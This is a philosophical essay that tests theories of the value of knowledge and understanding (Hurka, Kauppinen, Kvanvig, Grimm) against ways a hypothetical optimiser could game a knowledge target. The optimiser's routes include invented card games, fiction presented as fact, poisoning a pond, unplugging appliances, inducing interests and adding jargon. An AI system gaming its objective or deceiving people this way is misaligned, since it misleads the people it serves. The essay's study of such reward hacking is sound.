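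By itself, the weighting also makes it more rewarding to game the target with beliefs about one's own beliefs. Anna's belief that the bridge is green explains why she believes that she believes it, which explains the next belief in the series, and so on. If she understands this, seven such truths are worth 28 units, compared with 7 under a plain count.

Hurka calls his way of assigning numbers "simple minded" and attaches no significance to it, so the table does not refute his view. He used the model to show how connections between truths can add value. But anyone using his view to set a target would need a formula, and this is the only one he supplies.

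One could reduce the credit for distant explanations. Suppose a truth earns a full unit for each truth it explains directly, half a unit for each one a step further down, a quarter for the next, and so on. With 1,023 truths, the chain then scores about 3,065 and the tree 3,049, so the chain has almost no advantage. But physical laws explain much of biology only through chemistry, so they would lose most of the credit for explaining it, even though Ross preferred general principles because they lie behind so much else.

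### Variety and precision

Hurka adds two refinements. The first is that a truth has more relative generality if it explains truths of more varied kinds. Newton's laws were a great advance because they gave a single explanation for falling bodies on Earth and the motion of planets round the sun, which people had considered separate subjects. Explaining only more cases of falling bodies would have been less illuminating.

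Whether the refinement solves the problem of the dominoes depends on how one applies it. Suppose a truth counts for one unit, plus one for each kind of truth it explains, however many truths of that kind there are. Each domino except the last explains one kind of thing, so it counts for 2 units, and the whole row totals 2,045. A law that explains 1,022 phenomena of ten different kinds counts for 11 units and the phenomena for 1 each, which totals only 1,033. The dominoes still score higher because nearly every one of them explains something. The result changes if we also halve the value of each further truth of the same kind, which is one way to apply Hurka's idea of kinds with diminishing value. The dominoes then total just under 4 units. The phenomena total nearly 2 units per kind, so with the law they come to about 31.

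His second refinement gives more value to precise knowledge. It is better to know that falling objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared than to know that the rate is between 8 and 12. Hurka suggests that someone who knows the precise figure knows more truths, since they also know that the rate is between 9 and 11, between 8.5 and 11.5, and so on, but he does not rely on this suggestion.

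Both refinements make sense for someone studying the actual world. Variety is hard to achieve there because separate subjects rarely have a common explanation, and precision takes careful measurement. In an invented system, variety and precision take no effort.

### Invented games

An optimiser could design a card game for the purpose. The first card has a fixed score. Every other card's score depends on the scores of all the cards before it, by a rule that applies to that card alone. One rule involves colours, another musical notes, and others coats of arms or soup ingredients. All the scores run to six decimal places. A player who has mastered the game can explain why the last card is worth 41.738602 by going back through the rest.

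With only 31 cards, the scores would count for 496 units on Hurka's model, nearly four times as much as the vaccine course, which also teaches 31 truths. Reducing the credit for distant explanations would make no difference, because every card's score depends directly on all the earlier ones. The player also knows the rules, which help to explain the scores, so adding more arbitrary rules raises the game's total. In a version with 1,023 cards, the scores alone would count for 523,776 units, and including the rules would raise the total to 1,047,551.

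An obvious response is to treat everything about a card game as one kind, so that a million truths about it are worth very little. But treating chess or chemistry as a single kind would make a lifetime of studying it almost worthless too. Hurka could hardly accept that, since he admires people who devote their lives to golf or chess, and he values understanding of subjects as narrow as car engines. A narrow subject must therefore contain many kinds of truth. If chess openings and endgames can be different kinds, it is hard to say why the colours and the soups cannot.

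Kauppinen also calls chess comparatively shallow, but thinks it is worth understanding. In his view, it would be better for a person to study chess carefully and understand it deeply than to reason badly about atomic physics and grasp it by luck. He explains the difference in depth by comparing biology with baseball. Human biology helps explain why certain players do well and why some rules are as they are, but baseball explains nothing about biology. Someone who understands biology can also answer more questions. By this test the card game is about as shallow as a subject can be, because nothing outside the game depends on it. Hurka's measure misses this because it counts how many truths a person has explained, even if they are all truths about the game.

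Chess also has few rules for how much they explain. A beginner can learn them in an afternoon, and they account for an enormous number of positions. The card game has about one rule for every score, so a player has to memorise almost as much as the rules explain. A measure could subtract something for every rule or fact a person must accept without explanation, and chess would then do far better. This is close to Schmidhuber's idea that a good explanation shortens the description of what it explains, and Yudkowsky's encryption device shows how a machine could exploit that idea. Hurka leaves open how his measure can value simplicity and elegance as well as complexity.

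Kraut's explanation of why games are worth playing would help here. Hurka holds that a complex plan can make for a valuable achievement even if its goal is trivial. Kraut objects that carefully demolishing every building in the world and saving the materials would then be quite an achievement. He thinks chess is good for people because it develops worthwhile mental capacities, and that a complicated plan with a trivial goal is worthless if it develops none. If we extend this to knowledge, the card game is worth only as much as the mental powers it trains, which seem to be mainly memory and patience. But this is no longer a formal measure, since someone has to judge which powers are worth training.

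### Fictional worlds and false theories

An optimiser could also write an encyclopedia of an imaginary country, with its own geology, grammar, law and cookery. Readers would learn that the northern dialect lost a verb tense because the salt trade collapsed, and that the trade collapsed because a river changed its course. They would know that these things are true in the fiction, because their evidence is the encyclopedia, and the author's decisions explain what it says.

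Hurka has a better answer to this than to the card game. The river did not exist, so it caused nothing, and the real explanation of all these facts is that the author made them up. If so, the readers don't have a long chain of explanations. They have one truth that explains all the others, and the 1,023 truths together are worth 2,045 units. In the card game the explanations are genuine, because under the rules the earlier scores do determine the later ones.

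The fiction scores higher if the optimiser presents it as fact, because Hurka gives some credit for false beliefs that people have good reason to hold. Take the tree of seven truths worth 17 units, and suppose that the belief at the top is false. If the person also has no justification for it, it adds nothing, and the six truths below still contribute 10 units. If the evidence supports both the belief and the idea that it explains the others, Hurka counts it at half value, so it adds 3.5 units instead of the 7 that knowledge would add, and the total is 13.5.

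This improves on Hurka's earlier view. Kraut had objected that Hurka could not explain why Aristotle used his time well when he studied biology, given that Aristotle's explanations relied on things that do not exist, such as permanent species. On the new version, Aristotle gets half credit for his beliefs if they were justified.

In Hurka's illustration, when one justified false belief explains another, the connection is worth a quarter of a unit. Seven justified false beliefs in a chain are worth half a unit each, or 3.5 units, and the 21 connections between them add 5.25. The total is 8.75 units, compared with 7 for seven unconnected truths that the person knows. With 1,023 beliefs in each set, the false chain is worth about 131,200 units and the separate truths 1,023. A trusted publisher could therefore raise its readers' score more by inventing a history of the world in which everything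 has a cause than by telling them a thousand real but unrelated facts. A target that only counted true beliefs would give no credit for the invented history.

Again, the numbers are only illustrative. If we gave no credit for connections between falsehoods, seven false beliefs would never earn more than 3.5 units. Aristotle would then get credit for each of his mistaken beliefs but none for building them into a system, which was surely the most impressive thing about them.

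### Importance as what interests people

The simplest objection to the card game is that nobody cares about it. Goldman could raise this objection, since he counts only truths on topics that interest people. So could Alston, who said that the basic goal of thinking is to believe truths rather than falsehoods "about matters that are of interest or importance to us". In another passage that Treanor quotes, Susan Haack divided the goal of inquiry into two parts, with truth as one and interest or importance as the other. She added that the two can conflict, since truths are much easier to get if one accepts trivial ones.

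On this view, the card game, the dominoes and the imaginary country are not worth understanding until somebody takes an interest in them. Chess is worth understanding because many people find it fascinating. The view also avoids arguments about whether an ocean matters more than a rock pool, since a child who has spent all morning at the pool may care much more about the pool.

If knowledge matters only when it answers to a person's interests, some real losses also go uncounted. Kauppinen's cult might keep its children ignorant by making sure they never become curious about the world, and on this view they would lose nothing by their ignorance. On Hurka's measure, which ignores interests, their ignorance can count as a great loss.

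Whether an optimiser would try to change people's interests depends on what is supposed to be good. Hurka distinguishes two forms of the desire theory of well-being. In the first, the good is the combination of having a desire and satisfying it, so people should form strong desires that are sure to be satisfied, such as a desire that grass be green. In the second, which most desire theorists hold, the good is whatever the person wants, and the desire is only a condition of its being good. This second form gives people no reason to acquire new basic desires, because it starts from the ones they already have.

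Views about interest divide in the same way. If satisfied curiosity is itself the good thing, the town that an optimiser has made fascinated by telephone numbers is a success. If interest is only a condition, creating an interest achieves nothing in itself. But whoever designs a score has to specify whose interests count and when. If the score uses the interests people have when their knowledge is measured, the optimiser can still raise it by changing those interests beforehand.

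Fixing the list in advance, say by asking everyone today what they want to know, would remove that reward. It would also remove much of the point of education, because part of a good teacher's job is to make children curious about subjects that few seven-year-olds wonder about, such as algebra or the causes of the First World War.

A more sophisticated version would use the interests people would have if they were well informed. Taken literally, this makes little sense, because a person who knew everything would have nothing left to be curious about. Some desire theorists avoid a similar problem by asking what a person, if fully informed, would want for their actual, uninformed self. That question is sensible, but its answer depends on what makes some truths more worth knowing than others, which is what the appeal to interests was meant to explain.

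One could instead exclude interests that come from manipulation. Kauppinen notes that philosophers often understand manipulation as bypassing a person's ability to reason. A drug that made people love telephone numbers would do that, but a well-run card league with prizes, good commentators and local heroes would not. People come to love chess and football in much the same way as they would come to love the card league.

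A powerful enough optimiser could manipulate importance as well as interest. Truths about vaccines are important even to people who find them boring, because their health depends on them, but the optimiser could make other things important too. If universities admitted students based on their card scores, every ambitious teenager would have an excellent reason to learn the game.

Requiring both generality and interest would rule out more than either does alone. Telephone numbers explain nothing, so a town that loved them would still score badly. The card game would score nothing until people wanted to play it, and few would want to play a game with a separate rule for every card. The optimiser would have to design a game with enough depth to score well and enough appeal to hold people's attention. The result might be something like chess, which would be much better than a town of people reciting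 pi. But if the game were easier to teach than medicine, the optimiser would teach the game instead, and the residents would know very little about vaccines.

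## The proposal to value understanding in place of belief

Hurka gives every truth some value and adds more for the connections between truths. A more radical repair gives truths no value in themselves and values only understanding, which means grasping how the facts of a subject depend on one another.

### What understanding adds to true beliefs

Suppose someone has memorised hundreds of truths about car engines from a manual. According to Kauppinen, to understand an engine they must also grasp how its parts affect one another, so that they can work out what would happen if something changed. For instance, they could say how igniting the fuel a moment later would change the piston's movement, and how that would affect the crankshaft, even if the manual never mentioned it.

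Philosophers call this grasp of a whole subject objectual understanding, and distinguish it from understanding why one particular thing happened. Neither comes automatically with knowledge. *The Value of Understanding* (Grimm 2011) describes someone who learns from a reliable fire chief that faulty wiring burned down his house, but cannot see how wiring could start a fire. A student can likewise know from a teacher that force equals mass times acceleration, and have no idea how to use the law. The philosopher Philip Kitcher observed that science teachers often meet students who do well on test questions that require recall but badly on those that require applying a law.

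Grimm also uses a dialogue by Lewis Carroll in which a tortoise accepts the premises of a simple argument but never sees that the conclusion follows. The Tortoise grants that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. He then grants one further statement of the same sort after another, and Achilles writes them all in a notebook. If the Tortoise believed everything in the notebook, he would have endless true beliefs about the argument without grasping it, and a simple count of true beliefs would rank him above most logicians.

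### Whether understanding is worth more than knowledge

In *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding*, Kvanvig argues that people overrate knowledge because it is closely related to the things really worth having. As DePaul and Grimm (2007) explain in *Review Essay on Jonathan Kvanvig's The Value of Knowledge*, he reasons that if knowledge matters as such, it should be worth more than its parts. A true belief from a reliable source seems no better than the same true belief from an unreliable one, just as a good cup of espresso is no better because a reliable machine made it. Kvanvig accepts that having good reasons adds some value. But knowledge also requires a condition that rules out luck like Claire's with the broken clock. After decades of work, philosophers' proposals for this condition have become so complicated that Kvanvig doubts anyone should care whether a belief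 meets them.

Kvanvig's account of understanding is much simpler. A person understands when they grasp how facts are connected and the facts are connected in that way. It makes no difference how the person came to grasp this, so Kvanvig needs no condition about luck. Both the truth and the grasp are worth having.

DePaul and Grimm question both parts of the argument. A complicated definition does not make the thing it defines worthless, because people can fail to recognise something they value under an unfamiliar description. Luck also seems to spoil understanding. They imagine a reader who trusts a dishonest reporter's invented accounts of the World Cup. The reporter writes that the United States scored the winning goal against Italy because the Italian goalkeeper slipped in the mud, and by coincidence that is what happened. The reader grasps a real connection, but does not seem to understand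 why the goal went in. Grimm had already argued in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* (2006) that understanding is a kind of knowledge and that luck can undermine it in the same way.

Duncan Pritchard values understanding because he thinks it is always an achievement, and that achievements are worth having for their own sake. Knowledge is not always an achievement. In an example by Jennifer Lackey, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, a visitor to Chicago learns the way to the Sears Tower by asking a passer-by, and gains this knowledge mostly thanks to the passer-by's abilities. Pritchard thinks understanding always takes real effort or skill, because the learner has to fit the pieces together.

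Grimm replies that people can get understanding from others too. Suppose the homeowner does see how bad wiring starts fires. Once the chief tells him the cause, he understands why his house burned down, although the chief did all the investigating. Grimm suggests crediting the chief for the accuracy of the explanation and the homeowner for grasping it. But sometimes a teacher deserves most of the credit even for the grasping, as when Socrates leads a slave boy through a geometrical proof step by step.

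Hurka (2024) doubts that any of this separates understanding from knowledge. People who rank understanding above knowledge may be assuming that a body of knowledge is worth only the sum of its parts, with the connections between them adding nothing. Hurka thinks a whole can be worth more than its parts, so understanding can simply be knowledge in an especially valuable arrangement. Well-connected beliefs can also fall short of knowledge, as Aristotle's did, but Hurka considers it a purely verbal question whether to call them "understanding". Berit Brogaard made a related objection to Kvanvig, who compares understanding a whole subject with knowing single facts. She argues that the fair comparison is with knowing a whole subject, which also requires a person's beliefs to fit together.

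If Hurka is right, valuing understanding and valuing well-connected knowledge differ mostly in wording. Anyone setting a target still has to decide whether unconnected truths are worth anything and whether people get extra credit for each truth they actually explain. Kauppinen disagrees with Hurka on both questions.

### Kauppinen's theory

Kauppinen is dissatisfied with objective lists because they don't explain why knowledge or understanding should be on them. His own theory, which has four steps, is a form of perfectionism, the view that a good life consists in flourishing as the kind of being one is.

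1. What is good for people is to flourish as the kind of beings they fundamentally are.
2. What they fundamentally are depends on the capacities that define them as individuals. In adults these include the capacity for feeling and the ability to reason about what to believe and what to do.
3. To flourish is to succeed at the aims built into using those capacities, which takes more than using them.
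4. People who reason about how things are try to find out what is true, but also why it is true and how it fits with the rest of what they believe.

He concludes from these that grasping a subject competently is good for a person, provided the subject is fundamental enough to contribute to a comprehensive and coherent model of reality. Biology is more fundamental than baseball because it explains more.

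On this view, isolated true beliefs do not benefit anyone in themselves. Someone who steps outside and sees that it is raining has learned something useful but has hardly used reason. Even knowing important truths is not enough unless the person understands them.

The fourth step is the most doubtful. Someone who wonders why a tumble-dryer has stopped usually wants dry clothes and has no interest in a model of the universe. Kauppinen distinguishes a person's own purpose from the aim that anyone must have to count as reasoning. This distinction helps, but a person seems able to reason well about a dryer, reach the right answer and stop there. Kauppinen also admits that he has not fully defended the perfectionism that the theory depends on.

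Kauppinen also ranks the ways people fall short. Understanding chess through careful study comes first, ahead of grasping atomic physics by luck. He thinks how people inquire reveals more about them as thinkers than what they inquire into, since practical needs properly affect their choice of subject. But success matters too. He compares a physicist whose trusted instruments produce plausible random results, and who ends up with a deeply mistaken theory, with someone who watches children playing football and, by a freak chain of associations, comes to understand chess. He thinks the second person does better. At the bottom is the person who reasons badly about something shallow and gets nowhere, such as someone who cannot work out whether the actor Michael Douglas was born before his own father. Kauppinen thinks this person would have been better off never wondering.

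### The cheats that this stops

A target based on Kauppinen's theory would be harder to meet with several of the earlier cheats, though he does not propose one himself. The number of grains of sand on a beach explains almost nothing, so knowing it, even for a thousand beaches, would add almost nothing to anyone's model of the world.

Valuing understanding also removes the incentive to keep forming beliefs about one's own beliefs. Under Hurka's simple model, Anna earned more credit for every belief she added to the chain. Kauppinen does not require people to hold the beliefs that their understanding would let them explain. Once Anna sees how each belief about her beliefs can lead to another, she can answer a question about the millionth as easily as one about the third, so she gains nothing by forming a million of them. Likewise, someone who understands why one domino knocks over the next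 gains nothing by watching a thousand fall.

Moving the library to match the misprinted guide does little for understanding either. The residents have a true belief about where the library is but a mistaken model of why it is there, and walking past the building will not correct the model. If asked where the library would be had the guide said Church Lane, a resident will say that it would still be on Mill Street and that the guide would be wrong. In fact, the benefactor would have moved it to Church Lane.

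Emily's bargain with the imps would not improve her understanding of how the garden works either. Suppose she knows how the children in the summerhouse decide whether to come out. She understands this equally well whether or not she believes there is a child on the grass, so deceiving her would only make more of her beliefs accurate.

Sometimes, though, a benefactor can make an explanation true. Suppose 1,000 residents think that the street lamps come on because a sensor detects dusk, when a council worker actually switches them on every evening. If the benefactor installed a sensor, the residents would have the right explanation, and they could correctly predict that the lamps would come on if a storm darkened the sky at noon. On Kvanvig's account they would understand the lamps at once, since he does not think it matters how they got the explanation. DePaul and Grimm would presumably say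 that the match between the explanation and the facts was still an accident from the residents' point of view, at least until they had seen the lamps respond to a storm. Nobody can change gravity to fit people's mistaken beliefs about it, but many of the things people try to understand are machines and institutions that someone could rebuild.

### Easy explanations

Carter and Gordon, in *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem*, argue that someone can come to understand why something happened without real effort or skill. In their example, Lauren wonders why her tumble-dryer has stopped and finds that it is unplugged. She now understands why it stopped, but working this out is not a real achievement in the way that working out why M-theory, a theory in physics, needs eleven dimensions would be.

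This would be a serious problem for a target that counted explanations. If 10,000 residents had ten appliances each, an optimiser could produce 100,000 new pieces of understanding by unplugging them all overnight and letting their owners find out why nothing worked. It could do the same the next night. Counting only achievements in Pritchard's sense would not help much, because an optimiser could also create obstacles, such as hiding the plugs behind panels that took an hour to open.

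Carter and Gordon propose valuing rich understanding of a broad subject. They compare Forrest, a novice fire officer who spots faulty wiring because his training covered it in the first few days, with a scientist who is an expert on chemical reactions in fires. Both understand why a certain house burned down, but Forrest can say little more. The scientist can also answer many different questions about what would have happened in other conditions, and can easily fit new information into what she already understands. Carter and Gordon think single explanations seem valuable only when they are backed by this sort of understanding.

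Unplugged dryers would then count for nothing. But "broad" and Kauppinen's "fundamental enough" both set a threshold, so an optimiser would look for the easiest subject that passed. Kauppinen concedes that it is unclear what counts as one subject. Physics might be one, or the physics of Mars might be one by itself. His theory partly guards against collecting unrelated easy subjects, because each has to contribute to a single model of what there is. But he ranks chess studied well above physics studied badly, which weakens that protection. The ranking is sensible advice for a student who has to choose, but an optimiser that could teach everyone chess well and only rush them through physics would have a reason to stop at chess.

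### A world that a small model covers

A comprehensive model accounts for a large share of what there is. That share can increase because people learn more or because there is less to learn.

If 40 species live in Hurka's pond and each could affect any of the other 39, there are 40 × 39 = 1,560 possible influences to understand. A biologist who has worked out 300 of them understands about 19%. If someone poisoned every species except three that she had studied thoroughly, only six possible influences would remain, and she would understand 100% without learning anything new. People who predict well because they sit in a dark room have gained in a similar way.

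If the score measured the amount she understands instead of the share, the poisoning would lower it from 300 to 6. But a score based on amounts gives an optimiser a reason to complicate the world in ways that are easy to learn, for example by inventing a card game. So either score can reward someone for altering the pond.

Simplifying the world is often good, because things like clearer tax forms and standard electrical sockets are easier to understand. Scientists usually simplify their models instead. Catherine Elgin, a philosopher also discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that no real gas behaves exactly as the ideal gas law describes, yet the law improved scientists' understanding of real gases. She concludes that understanding need not consist of truths. A target that counted only truths would give no credit for some of the best explanations in science, but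 one that also counted fictions would have to distinguish helpful ones from misleading ones.

The obvious defence against poisoning the pond is to require people to understand the world as it was found. If the score always used the original 1,560 influences, removing species would not raise it. Neither would installing a sensor in the street lamps, because the residents would still be wrong about how the lamps used to work.

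The defence also excludes new facts that nobody created to raise the score. If a drought or the arrival of a new fish changed the pond, the biologist would get no credit for studying what had changed. With a starting date of 1980, nobody would get credit for understanding the internet. The score could include new facts unless someone had created them to raise it, but that would require finding out why every change had happened, and a change can have more than one motive. Officials who simplify a tax form, for example, may want both to save time and to help people understand their taxes.

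### Explanations that only feel right

So far the target has measured what people actually understand. In practice, a common way to find this out is to ask them. Linda Zagzebski has argued that people cannot understand something without understanding that they do, which would make their answers reliable. Grimm counters with J. D. Trout's examples of people who were sure they had grasped a connection that did not exist, such as one between black bile and melancholy, or between the zodiac and a person's fortunes.

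Grimm therefore argues that people can probably tell whether they have an explanation that makes sense to them, which he calls subjective understanding, but cannot tell by reflection alone whether it is accurate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), the philosopher of science Carl Hempel was wary of tying explanation to understanding for a similar reason. He noted that an explanation can end someone's puzzlement and still be useless to science. Henk de Regt later argued that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual understanding.

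Nguyen, in *The seductions of clarity*, explains how someone could exploit the feeling of clarity. Nobody can investigate everything, so people take this feeling as a signal that they have looked into a matter for long enough. Anyone who can make a system of beliefs seem clearer than it is can get people to stop before they find its flaws. Real understanding makes it easier to classify things, see connections and come up with new explanations, so a manipulator has to imitate that ease. A conspiracy theory that explains every event in the news by the same hidden plot imitates it very well.

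Even honest explanations can satisfy people without helping them to understand. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo ran nine experiments with 6,698 people and identified when jargon makes scientific explanations more satisfying to non-experts, even though it makes them harder to understand. Non-experts have to rely on experts, and may take technical terms as a sign that the writer is one. An optimiser scored on readers' satisfaction could therefore be rewarded for adding jargon that left them understanding less.

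On one reading of Kvanvig's later work, which Grimm offers with some hesitation, understanding is valuable because it satisfies people's natural desire to make sense of things and so brings their inquiry to a proper end. If feeling that they had made sense of things were enough, horoscopes could satisfy that desire. Grimm objects that people want to actually make sense of the world, and that a believer in the zodiac ought to keep looking. He still suspects that the feeling has some value of its own, even when the explanation is wrong. A target that included this value would reward a good astrologer a little. Kauppinen would count the astrologer's work as harm, since he lists a false sense of understanding among the things that make a life worse.

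### Tests and memorised answers

Testing people's understanding is better than asking them to rate it, but people can pass many tests by memorising the answers. Suppose an exam on Newton's second law gives a mass and an acceleration, each a whole number from 1 to 100, and asks for the force. There are 10,000 possible questions. If the exam always draws on the same 500, a student can memorise the answers in a little over four hours, at thirty seconds each, and get full marks.

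Questions that the student has never seen expose memorisation. If the examiner chooses at random from all 10,000, the student who memorised 500 answers can expect to score 5%. However, a student who has learned only to multiply the two numbers will get everything right and may still not know what a force is. To catch that student, the examiner needs a new kind of question, such as why passengers lurch forward when a bus brakes. Once such questions become familiar, an optimiser can drill people in them too.

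This reply therefore requires a steady supply of unfamiliar questions from examiners who understand the subject and do not work for the optimiser. For disputed subjects, Kauppinen suggests a demanding standard from John Stuart Mill. People who have learned all the right opinions still understand them poorly unless they can answer the best arguments on the other side. If no real opponents are available, someone has to imagine them.

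Tests also miss understanding that people cannot put into words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the possibility that handling a thing can let people grasp how its parts are connected. A mechanic who can fix any engine but cannot explain how would do badly in a written exam. The mechanic could show this understanding in a practical test, but practical tests are slower and more expensive, and nobody can set one on the causes of the First World War.

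### Requiring people to find out for themselves

A target could instead give credit only for what people work out by their own inquiry. Memorised answers and soothing explanations would then not count. Kauppinen gives this idea some support, because he cares so much about how people inquire. He says working out how blood circulates is a greater achievement than learning it at medical school.

Taken strictly, though, the requirement would do great harm, because nobody could rediscover more than a tiny part of medicine in a lifetime. It would also give an optimiser a reason to destroy textbooks. Kauppinen notes that the most useful subjects leave less room for creative discovery because so many people have already explored them, and destroying the existing results would make room again.

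He does not take it so strictly. He counts relying on others and working with them as part of competent inquiry, and he says that anyone who grasps astrophysics shows some excellence of mind, however they came to grasp it. A medical student who learns from lectures, asks questions and can then reason about new patients would get nearly full credit. That seems right, but it lets the optimiser do most of the work of producing the student's understanding. The student's own part then has to be judged by what the student can do afterwards, so the target again requires testing with unfamiliar questions.

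Even under the generous version, much of what people learn from one another no longer counts. The visitor to Chicago gets no credit for knowing where the Sears Tower is, which may not matter much. But suppose a soldier is missing and his parents do not know whether he is alive. An official who has just heard that he is safe could tell them in a few seconds. The news would explain very little and would not improve their model of the world, so a target for understanding would give the official no reason to call them.

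Kauppinen allows one exception that might cover such cases. If relationships are good in themselves, and having one consists partly of believing certain truths about the other person, then ignorance of those truths takes away part of that good. The parents' case and Hawkins's case of the woman who forgets her children may qualify. But the knowledge would then be valuable because of the relationship, and a target for understanding alone would leave that knowledge out.
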